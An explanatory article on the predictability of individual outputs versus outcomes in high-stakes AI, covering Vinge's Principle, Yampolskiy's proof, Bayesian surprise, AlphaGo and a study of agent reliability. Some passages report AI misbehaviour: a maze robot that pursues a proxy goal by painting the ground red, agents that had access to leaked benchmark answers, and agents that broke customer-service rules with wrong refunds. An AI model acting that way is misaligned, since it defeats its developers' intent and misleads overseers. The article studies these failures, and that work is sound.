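# Predictability of individual outputs versus performance in high-stakes AI systems

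## What does it mean to predict a system's individual outputs?

Predictability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which someone can say ahead of time what a system will do, or how well it will do it. These are different abilities, but arguments about AI in hospitals and cockpits often confuse them. A modern chess engine will beat any human, though its opponent often cannot predict its next move. Similarly, a doctor using a program that reads scans more accurately than specialists can have good reason to trust its results over a year, but little idea what it will report on a difficult scan, or why. Rules in medicine and aviation often require reasons, recommendations that a professional can review, or evidence about how equipment behaves. Whether an AI system can satisfy these rules depends partly on which kind of predictability it has.

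Researchers use "predictability" in both senses. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to precisely and consistently predict an intelligent system's specific actions, even when they know its goals. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies predictability to measurable results such as correctness and safety. It treats full prediction of behaviour as often impractical and sometimes unwanted, since people use AI partly to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989:2022, as quoted in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3), defines predictability as a property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output", which could fit either sense.

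### Outputs and outcomes

An individual output is what a system does in one case, such as a diagnosis, an advisory to a pilot, or a move in a game. Output predictability is how well someone can say in advance what that output will be.

A chess study gives a rough measure of how well experts can predict a system's outputs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. The players picked AlphaZero's move in 0 of 12, 4 of 12, 3 of 12 and 6 of 16 puzzles, a quarter of the total. That probably understates how often a champion would match the program in ordinary play, because the researchers chose positions that illustrate ideas missing from human games.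 The measure is also indirect, because the players were looking for the best move rather than guessing the program's. After studying AlphaZero's lines of play for these puzzles, they matched it in 24 of 51 new ones. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because only four players took part, but it suggests that how well a person can predict a system's outputs depends partly on that person's training.

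Superhuman performance means better measured results than the best human experts on a defined task. AlphaZero's strength at chess is an example. Chess has fixed rules and a rating scale that ranks both people and programs. If a program outperforms radiologists at finding one disease on one kind of scan, that result doesn't measure how well it would find other diseases or read scans from another manufacturer's machine.

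Outcome predictability is how well someone can tell in advance whether the result will be good (correct, safe) without knowing the output itself. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. The article *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves but still knew that it would steer the game towards a win.

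Predicting whether a system will succeed is easy when it nearly always does. When it succeeds only fairly often, its average performance leaves out much that would help predict individual outcomes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, all with the same expected performance of 62.5%. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is and car B's on how thick the fog is, so a passenger who knows the relevant condition can tell whether to get in. The success of cars C and D depends on both conditions. Cars E and F succeed and fail in no simple pattern of road and weather. Although the six cars have the same average, someone about to drive into the mountains on a foggy evening would have reason to prefer some over others.

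Knowing where car A succeeds also lets its operator set an operating envelope, the conditions in which testing has shown that a system performs well enough for use. Car E performs no worse overall, but nobody can set one for it from road and weather alone.

Many systems attach a confidence figure to each output, which is a forecast of whether that output is right. Calibration is how closely these figures match actual success rates, so that outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the figures separate right outputs from wrong ones. A system that reads medical scans, is right nine times in ten and marks every scan "90%" has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its figures don't help a doctor choose which scans to check again.

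### Repeatability

A system is fully repeatable, or deterministic, if the same input always gives the same output. Its outputs can still be hard to predict. For example, a chess program with fixed settings can pick the same move from a position every time and still surprise anyone seeing that position for the first time.

If a program is repeatable, anyone with a copy can find out what it will do by running it beforehand. Sometimes there is no other way. Yampolskiy cites computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that people cannot predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. But running a program beforehand requires the exact input, and a hospital does not yet have the scans it will take tomorrow. A good outcome does not require repeatability either. A language model that words the same correct diagnosis differently on each run is not deterministic, but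 the difference in wording may not matter to the doctor who reads it.

### Explanations, interpretable models and black boxes

A case-by-case explanation gives the reason the system produced a particular output, not how it works in general. An example is "The score is high because the patient is over 65 and has low blood pressure." According to a note in the same ISO/IEC standard, explainability is about answering "Why?" without arguing that the course of action was the best available. An explanation can therefore be accurate even when the output is wrong.

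An interpretable model is one whose computation a person can follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete example, a model that an algorithm derived from Florida court data to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. The model predicts arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Anyone who knows these rules can predict the model's output for any person from their sex, age and number of prior offences.

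Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses much the same test. Under this test, interpretability depends on a model's size as well as its type. A rule list with hundreds of lines may fail, and Lipton notes that such a list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

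A black box is a model whose computation people cannot follow, even when they can inspect all of it. An engineer can print out every number in a large neural network and still not know why it labelled a scan malignant. Rudin also counts secret models as black boxes. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that has more than 130 inputs. She thinks, based on its documentation, that people could follow COMPAS if its owner published it.

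People who want to know why a black-box model produced an output usually turn to a post hoc explanation, which a separate method generates, or the model itself writes, after the output. Such an explanation may or may not help anyone predict the next output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses "simulatability" to mean the degree to which an explanation helps a person or program predict what a model will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods with human users and found that only two clearly improved users' predictions, each in one kind of trial. The users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

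An output can be surprising even when people can explain it, and predictable even when they can't. In one of the AlphaZero puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5, where it provoked a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This seems to give Black a free move, but Schut and colleagues found that the pawn move weakens the black king. White's queen sacrifice a few moves later works with the pawn on h6 and fails without it. By contrast, anyone can predict that a good image classifier will label a photograph of a Siberian husky correctly. Rudin shows a heat map of the parts of such a picture that the network relied on for that label, beside the map for the label "transverse flute". The two look essentially the same, so the map doesn't explain why the network chose "husky".

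### Four combinations

Output predictability and outcome predictability can each be high or low whatever the other is, and familiar systems illustrate all four combinations.

| | Outcome easy to predict | Outcome hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Output easy to predict | A thermostat. Below the set temperature it turns the heating on, and the room warms up. | A simple medical rule outside its proper conditions. Anyone can work out the score; few can tell whether acting on it will help. |
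| Output hard to predict | A chess engine against a human. The next move is a puzzle, the win is close to certain. | An untested model in new conditions. Nobody knows what it will do or whether that will be any good. |

An outcome can be easy to predict and still be bad. A smoke alarm without a battery is as predictable as a thermostat, because it is certain to stay silent and the result in a fire is certain to be bad. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that a model that always fails is fully predictable, and therefore recommends weighing predictability against expected performance.

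The medical rule resembles a real case that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015 and Lipton retells. A model of the risk of dying from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as *less* at risk. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less care, and the pattern behind their low scores would have disappeared. A doctor who learns that asthma lowers the score can predict which way it will move, but can't tell whether the score is safe to act on without knowing how those patients had been treated, which the score does not show. A doctor who also knows the treatment history can foresee the harm, so the rule moves to the left-hand column.

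*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a simple example, a classifier that assigns every case the same label. If such a classifier marked every chest scan "healthy", it would be deterministic and interpretable, and anyone could predict its outputs. Its overall error rate would also be easy to forecast, since it would equal the share of patients who are ill. But predicting which patients it would get wrong would require diagnosing them, which is the job the hospital wanted the program to do.

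*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out mathematically what an observer can infer from an AI's past behaviour alone about its decisions in a changed environment. Sometimes the observer can rule out certain decisions. In the paper's example of a medical AI, the observer can rule out none, because the recorded behaviour fits several internal models of the world that favour different choices. Records of behaviour in several environments can narrow the range of possible decisions.

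### Who is predicting, and with what

A system's place in the table depends on who is predicting its outputs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines predictability relative to a set of predictors with limited data, computing power and time, because some things look patternless only until someone finds a better method.

People trying to predict a system's outputs have different amounts of information and time. A developer has the code, the logs and weeks to run copies of the system. Even so, Yampolskiy observes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know every move their programs would make. A regulator with test results from thousands of cases can forecast an error rate, but seldom the particular error. A doctor has minutes and remembers how the program did on similar patients. A pilot may have seconds after an advisory sounds, so any useful expectation has to come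 from earlier training. Patients mostly have the result and someone's assurance that it is right.

Another program can also make the forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2022 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a small model estimated how likely versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, were to succeed at tidying up data. Rejecting tasks with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3's own confidence predicted success slightly better, but obtaining it required running GPT-3 first. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a language model to make similar forecasts. In one set-up, it receives a question and the name of another model, and replies yes or no to whether that model will answer correctly. It never sees the answer, so it predicts the outcome without predicting the output.

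### The practical question

If a health ministry or an aviation authority allowed only systems whose outputs people can predict or explain, it would give up good decisions that people can neither predict nor explain, along with any extra accuracy that black boxes offer. The size of that accuracy gain is disputed. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, and she suggested a rule against deploying one wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a rule would not reduce accuracy, but it leaves open the harder cases, where no equally good interpretable model exists.

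Allowing unpredictable systems also carries risks. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which reflected the equipment used rather than the patient's lungs. Such a system can perform well while the equipment stays the same, but a doctor looking at a single output would have no warning of a failure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* says regulators should ask whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, and treats explaining it afterwards as secondary. By that standard, a black box could be acceptable if the conditions in which it works reliably are well understood, while an interpretable model might not be if nobody can foresee its failures. A regulator considering a ban on unpredictable systems has to weigh how many correct diagnoses or avoided collisions it would forgo against how many unforeseen failures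 it would prevent.

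## Why should a better system be harder to predict?

A regulator who asks for both superhuman performance and predictable outputs may be asking for conflicting things. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play equally well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Arbital calls this Vinge's Principle, after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it. An author writing about a genius has to come up with the genius's ideas.

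According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a better system is harder to predict only if the domain is too complicated for perfect play and the person predicts without help from a machine.

The principle applies to human experts as well as programs. A patient who could predict everything a specialist would say would not need the specialist. However, a system can be hard to predict without being good. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital about a program that searches among options people find hard to handle. Such a program could constantly surprise people while performing worse than they do.

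### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would win but not which moves it would make. Arbital's term for this is Vingean uncertainty, in which people become less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome as the program becomes more capable.

Arbital illustrates the idea with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a human player writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities, so if she gives a move a 2% chance, RandomBlue plays it 2% of the time. She therefore has the same expectations about either opponent's next move in any single position, but she expects Deep Blue to play far better over a whole game.

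Suppose that in one position she gives a 60% probability to a knight move, 38% to a rook move and 2% to a queen sacrifice that looks like a blunder. If Deep Blue sacrifices the queen, she should worry. Deep Blue rated the sacrifice above every alternative, including the knight move she thought best. Since Deep Blue calculates better than she does, the most likely explanation is that the sacrifice is stronger than she realised. If RandomBlue sacrifices the queen, it has randomly picked a move that she had good reason to think poor, so she can take the queen and expect to win sooner.

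RandomBlue plays badly even when her forecasts are reasonable. If she gives blunders a combined chance of 2% on every turn, RandomBlue has about a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. Her forecasts can even be perfectly calibrated but useless. Arbital points out that giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance guarantees calibration. A RandomBlue built from those forecasts would be equally likely to play any legal move.

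A player with unlimited computing power could work through every continuation and see whether the sacrifice was sound, no matter who played it. Real players can't, so they treat Deep Blue's choice of a move as evidence that the move is good.

### Measuring surprise

An improbable move and a move that changes someone's mind are surprising in different senses. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the improbability of an observation its "surprisal" and illustrates the difference with an example from the researchers Itti and Baldi, a television showing static. Every pattern of random dots has a very high surprisal, but once the viewer knows that the signal has gone, the next pattern teaches her nothing.

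Itti and Baldi's own measure, Bayesian surprise, captures how far an observation changes a person's beliefs. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) gives it as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, taken between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it. For a list of hypotheses M and an observation D, the formula is:

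Bayesian surprise = sum over all M of P(M|D) × log₂[P(M|D) / P(M)]

Here P(M) is the probability the person gave a hypothesis beforehand, and P(M|D) is the probability she gives it afterwards. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the "wow". *Novelty or Surprise?* explains that one wow for a single hypothesis means its probability has doubled.

Suppose that in each game the chess player has reached a position where she thinks she has a 50% chance of winning, and that draws are impossible. Deep Blue's queen sacrifice lowers her estimate to 20%, while RandomBlue's raises it to 80%. The formula gives about 0.28 wows in both cases because it measures only how much her estimate changed, not whether it rose or fell.

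Yampolskiy proposes Bayesian surprise as a measure of how unpredictable an AI system is and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. He offers no data for this rule, and RandomBlue is a counterexample because it can surprise a much better player.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned Vinge's Principle into a short proof by contradiction in 2019, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats it word for word. It concerns superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. The steps are:

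1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is as smart as a superintelligence.
5. The supposition in step 1 must therefore be false.

*Unpredictability of AI* proves less than its title suggests. Yampolskiy's definition covers only precise and consistent prediction, and he says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. The subtitle of the published version refers to the impossibility of predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent. One missed decision is enough to refute the claim that someone can predict every decision, so the proof doesn't show that people will miss many decisions or important ones.

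Step 2 also needs the assumption that a prediction arrives before the player has to move, since it can't help her otherwise. In a comment on Arbital's page, a reader objects that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's next move by working through all its calculations on paper, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Someone who needed years to work out each move could predict Deep Blue perfectly and still lose on time.

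A computer removes the delay. A beginner with a copy of a deterministic chess engine can run it and name each of the engine's moves in advance. She can also play those moves, as step 2 requires, but this doesn't make her as good at chess as the engine, so step 3 fails. Arbital excludes this case with its condition about machine help, which Yampolskiy's proof also needs but doesn't state.

The proof also fails in very simple games. An adult who can play noughts and crosses perfectly can predict a perfect program's moves, except when it chooses between equally good ones. Arbital accepts this exception for extremely simple, closed domains, because no program can be superhuman where people already know the best play.

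### What computability theory adds

Yampolskiy places his result alongside Rice's theorem, published in 1953. Under this theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a particular output. The theorem does not directly support the claim that AI is unpredictable, because it concerns a procedure that must work for every program, while a hospital or an aviation authority needs to know about only one.

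Jaime Sevilla and John Burden make this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They compare the theorem with a limit in mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. They add that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

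In an essay for a contest on the risks of advanced AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a pocket calculator. Someone could write a program that does sums correctly only if some other program eventually stops running. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, so none can tell whether an arbitrary program is a reliable calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators, but the two think this limit matters for highly intelligent systems, which may be able to run any program. They put the burden on developers to show that such a system avoids the problem.

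Rice's theorem applies equally to good and bad programs, so it gives no reason to expect a better system to be harder to predict than a worse one.

Computational irreducibility likewise explains why a developer may have no shortcut to running a program, but it doesn't stop the developer from running it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) similarly argues that one agent, Alice, needs only slightly more computing power than another, Bob, to predict what he will do. The time hierarchy theorem rules out simulating programs that take *n*² steps in significantly fewer steps, but it doesn't rule out simulating them in about the same number.

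Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. They found that some irreducible processes become predictable when an observer ignores small-scale detail and follows only large-scale behaviour. Similarly, a chess player may be unable to predict any single future move but still know who will win.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a different argument for a trade-off between intelligence and predictability. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation for certain in advance. If a simple method could predict with certainty whether a system would behave safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply that method to itself. It would then know the result before deliberating, which contradicts the assumption, so no such method exists.

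They admit that the assumption rests on intuition and that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts, since people forecast their own decisions all the time. For example, a person can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They still worry that a probabilistic forecast of a dangerous system needs a provable error margin, and they know of no reliable way to get one for very general systems.

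### How many outputs have to be unpredictable?

None of these arguments shows how much predictability people must give up for a given gain in performance. In a task with right and wrong answers, simple arithmetic puts a limit on that amount.

Suppose a doctor using the best method available to her reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, and a program reads 95 correctly. If she could predict the program's reading on 97 of the scans, she could copy her predictions and lose at most three of its correct answers. She would then read at least 92 scans correctly, but her best method gets only 90, so she can predict at most 95 of the program's readings. She can still predict most of them. If each scan has only two possible readings and she expects the program to agree with her, her predictions will be right on between 85 and 95 scans, depending on how far their mistakes overlap.

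The program's advantage comes entirely from the scans on which it and the doctor disagree, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If a hospital counted the program's reading only when it matched what the doctor expected, the results would be no better than the doctor's own.

In chess, the outputs build on each other, so a few missed predictions can matter more. Someone who correctly predicts 90% of a program's moves will miss about four in a game where the program makes 40. If the predictions are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. An even chance of getting them all right would require about 98.3% accuracy on each move.

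Real predictions aren't independent. Almost anyone can guess the move when a program recaptures a piece or moves out of check, and the misses probably cluster in complicated positions, which also tend to decide games. If the predictor played the program's side and followed her predictions, she would make 36 of its moves and replace the other four with her own. She might still win if the four she replaced were routine, but if one of them was the sacrifice that won the game, the other 36 might matter very little. A system can therefore be predictable in most of its outputs and still be unpredictable where its decisions matter most.

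People can also know a lot about which outputs are possible without knowing which one to expect. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock over the board. Similarly, a program that can only mark a scan "suspicious" or "clear" will never prescribe a drug, even if its verdict is hard to guess.

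### Move 37

The standard example of a superhuman system's surprising output comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 went against conventional teaching. Google, which owned DeepMind, reported after the match that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing that move.

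Fan Hui, a professional Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes two neural networks, a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. DeepMind first trained the system on thousands of expert games to learn how people play, then had it improve by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo could therefore rate a move as very unlikely for a human and still choose it.

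The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate of the chance that a human would play move 37. It doesn't measure how well DeepMind's engineers, or anyone else, could have predicted AlphaGo's move, and one move can't show whether the estimate was well calibrated. Still, a spectator who used a top professional's likely move to predict AlphaGo's would almost certainly have got move 37 wrong.

Google also puts the chance of a human playing Lee's move 78, in the fourth game, at 1 in 10,000, and credits the move with winning him the game. As with Deep Blue's imagined queen sacrifice, a strong player's unlikely move was bad for the opponent, in this case the program.

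AlphaGo won the match 4–1. According to Google's account, the score surprised everyone, including DeepMind. The moves were unpredictable, and the result looks predictable only in hindsight. Before the match, the program's public record against professionals consisted of a 5–0 win over Fan Hui, the European champion. The engineers knew AlphaGo's goal but had much less evidence that it could achieve it against Lee.

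### When can people be confident about the result?

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is sure that they will arrive. To be this confident, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there. He doesn't even need to know where in the city they started.

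If any of these beliefs is false, his confidence is misplaced. For example, a skilled driver who secretly wants him to miss the flight will reliably take him somewhere else. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the chess argument to AI systems acting in the wider world. It says that smarter systems will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", which is reassuring only if we know what that destination is and want them to reach it.

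Arbital argues that people can sometimes predict a good deal about a system without knowing its goal. An engineer who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, even with no idea what the electricity was for. But the engineer still couldn't predict the outcome of switching the machine on, including whether it would be safe.

In chess and Go, the rules define what counts as a win. Systems that learn their behaviour in less clearly defined settings may pursue something other than what their developers intended. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its developers assume that its goal is to find the square, but its goal is actually red ground. When they release it with access to red paint, it paints the ground red. Its record in the maze would have looked perfect. The chest X-ray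 network made a similar mistake when it picked up on the word "portable".

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that appealing to a system's goal is often circular. If its "goal" is just a summary of what it tends to do, anyone who claims to know the goal is already claiming to predict its behaviour. If training produced the goal, someone has to find out what it is. They accept that writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but regard this as a fantasy for the kind of advanced AI developers are trying to build.

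A system also has to be competent in the conditions it actually meets. Superhuman Go programs have lost games to opponents who played in unusual ways. A program's win rate against ordinary professionals is good evidence about its next game against one, but much weaker evidence about a game against someone who has spent months looking for positions it misjudges. Similarly, the test results of a program that reads scans might be weaker evidence about its performance on a patient group that was rare in the test data. Vinge's Principle doesn't help us determine how far those results carry over to such patients, and the only way to find out is to measure how the program performs on them.

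## Have AI systems become more predictable as they improved?

If Arbital is right that people become more certain of a program's results as it improves, outcome predictability should have risen with performance. Measurements of language models released up to mid-2026 only partly support this. Newer models succeed more often, and the confidence they report is closer to their actual success rate. But many still solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and their reported confidence often does little to show which answers are wrong.

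### A formula for unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines unpredictability mathematically. The definition concerns results, so it measures outcome predictability.

Validity, V, is a score for how good a result is, such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Expected validity is the average of V over all the cases a system will handle. For a system that either succeeds or fails, this is its success rate, which AI developers have traditionally tried to maximize.

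Unpredictability, Q, is the lowest average loss that any available predictor can reach. For a system that handles one case at a time and keeps no memory between cases, the formula is:

Q = minimum, over all p̂ in F(b), of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

Here i is the case, s is the system and u is the user. A predictor, p̂, uses these to give a probability for each possible value of V. The actual result is v, and S is a penalty for the gap between the forecast and v. F(b) is the set of predictors that someone could build with a budget b of data, computing power and time, and the minimum selects the best of them. A longer version of the formula, for systems that change over time, adds the history of earlier cases and results and a horizon for how far ahead the predictor must forecast.

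A common choice for S is the Brier loss, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result. If a doctor gives a program a 90% chance of reading a scan correctly, her loss is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when it succeeds and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when it fails. Her expected loss is lowest when she states the probability she believes.

Even the best forecast can have a loss above zero. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 70%, which gives an average loss of 0.21 per toss. For a deterministic system, the best forecast would have zero loss if F(b) included every possible computer program, but *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that finding the perfect predictor would usually be intractable.

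In a 2022 experiment that the paper recounts, Burnell and colleagues predicted more accurately when they used more information. They forecast whether entrants in the AnimalAI Olympics competition would complete navigation tasks. Using the overall success rate as the forecast for every entrant produced a Brier loss of 0.248. Using each entrant's own success rate reduced the loss to 0.176, and adding three facts about the task (the reward's size, distance and position) reduced it to 0.154.

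### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose system A always solves the same 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 10, while system B has an independent 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both would average 90% on a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Best predictor's Brier loss | 0 | 0.09 |
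| Tasks solved on all five of five attempts | 90% | 59% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 90% | over 99.9% |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 when every attempt ends the same way and 0 when half succeed. For B, every task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

The third row can be calculated from the second. A forecaster who knows p for a task minimizes her average Brier loss by forecasting p, which gives a loss of p(1 − p). Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the lowest possible loss is 1 minus the consistency score, divided by 4. For B this is (1 − 0.64) ÷ 4 = 0.09.

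A's loss is zero only if the predictor can recognise the 10 tasks it fails. Someone who knows only that A succeeds nine times in ten will forecast 90% for every task and have an average loss of 0.09, the same as with B. She can improve her forecasts for A by trying it once on each task, because A fails the same tasks every time, but this doesn't work for B because the result of one attempt doesn't help her predict the next.

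Unlike A, B benefits from repeated attempts. If an operator runs B three times on each task and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right 97.2% of the time. Real systems probably gain less than B, because their attempts aren't independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together.

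*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people should put predictability ahead of performance when they design, choose and use AI systems. According to the paper, users need to know where a general-purpose system succeeds because nobody can verify it for every possible request. The paper adds that liability for harm often depends on whether someone could have foreseen it, and that people can't supervise a system effectively if they can't anticipate its failures.

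Choosing the more predictable system is hard to dispute when two systems perform equally well, but more questionable when it means accepting worse performance. A system that solves each task 97% of the time has a best possible loss of about 0.03, while A's is zero, but it leaves only three tasks in 100 unsolved. A fails 10 in 100, so it is the better choice only if someone else can solve at least eight of those. To strike the balance that the paper recommends, a buyer can compare systems on both measures and discard any that another system beats on both. In the AnimalAI Olympics, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, and according to the paper, such a comparison could favour Juohmaru.

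### From the 2024 results to the Princeton study

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, they found that people's estimates of a question's difficulty predicted fairly well whether GPT and LLaMA models would answer it correctly, but that people made poor use of this when trying to spot and reject wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues suggested penalising models more heavily in training for errors on easy tasks, so that failures would fall where people expect them.

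Those models are now several generations old. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested newer ones in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Their 15 models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each worked as an agent, meaning it carried out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a database.

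The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Every agent attempted every task five times.

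Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** is whether the success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user words the request differently.
- **Predictability** is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. The team asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished a task.
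- **Safety** is how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

Predictability has a narrower meaning here than in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. An agent's own confidence is only one possible predictor, and it becomes available after the agent has acted. Even if it predicts poorly, another predictor may do better.

The study's main finding is that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months of releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. These results don't continue the decline described in the 2024 paper's title, but the two studies measured different things, so comparing them can't show whether the earlier trend reversed.

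The overall score may understate progress. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and nearly every agent already scored close to the maximum on robustness, so a third of the score had little room to rise. The team left safety out of the average because a good average can hide a rare disaster. On safety, the newest models broke rules markedly less often, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

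### Repeated attempts at the same task

Rabanser and colleagues report that outcome consistency remained low across all the models. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, gives scores between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks.

With five attempts, a task scores 1 if they all end the same way, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. GPT-5.5 scores 0.71, so its attempts must have ended differently on between 30% and 45% of the tasks. System B would also score about 0.71 on average in a five-attempt test, a little above its true 0.64, because five attempts don't capture all of the variation.

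An agent that fails consistently can score high on outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80, higher than GPT-5.5. The four most accurate agents have the four highest scores, between 0.81 and 0.87, partly because high accuracy raises the lowest possible score. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can't score below 0.36, while one that succeeds half the time can score zero.

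Rabanser and colleagues also compared models by size. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often as consistent or more so. The team suggests that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways of solving a task. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

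The first version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were. An error in its formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five attempts didn't all succeed or all fail, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The final version corrects the error and blocks agents' access to several sources of GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them and online copies of the benchmark.

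### Confidence that doesn't pick out the errors

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* noted that training on human preferences had made language models' calibration significantly worse, citing a 2023 report by OpenAI. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models doing particularly well. Discrimination has also generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

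The study measures discrimination as the probability that an agent assigned higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.54.

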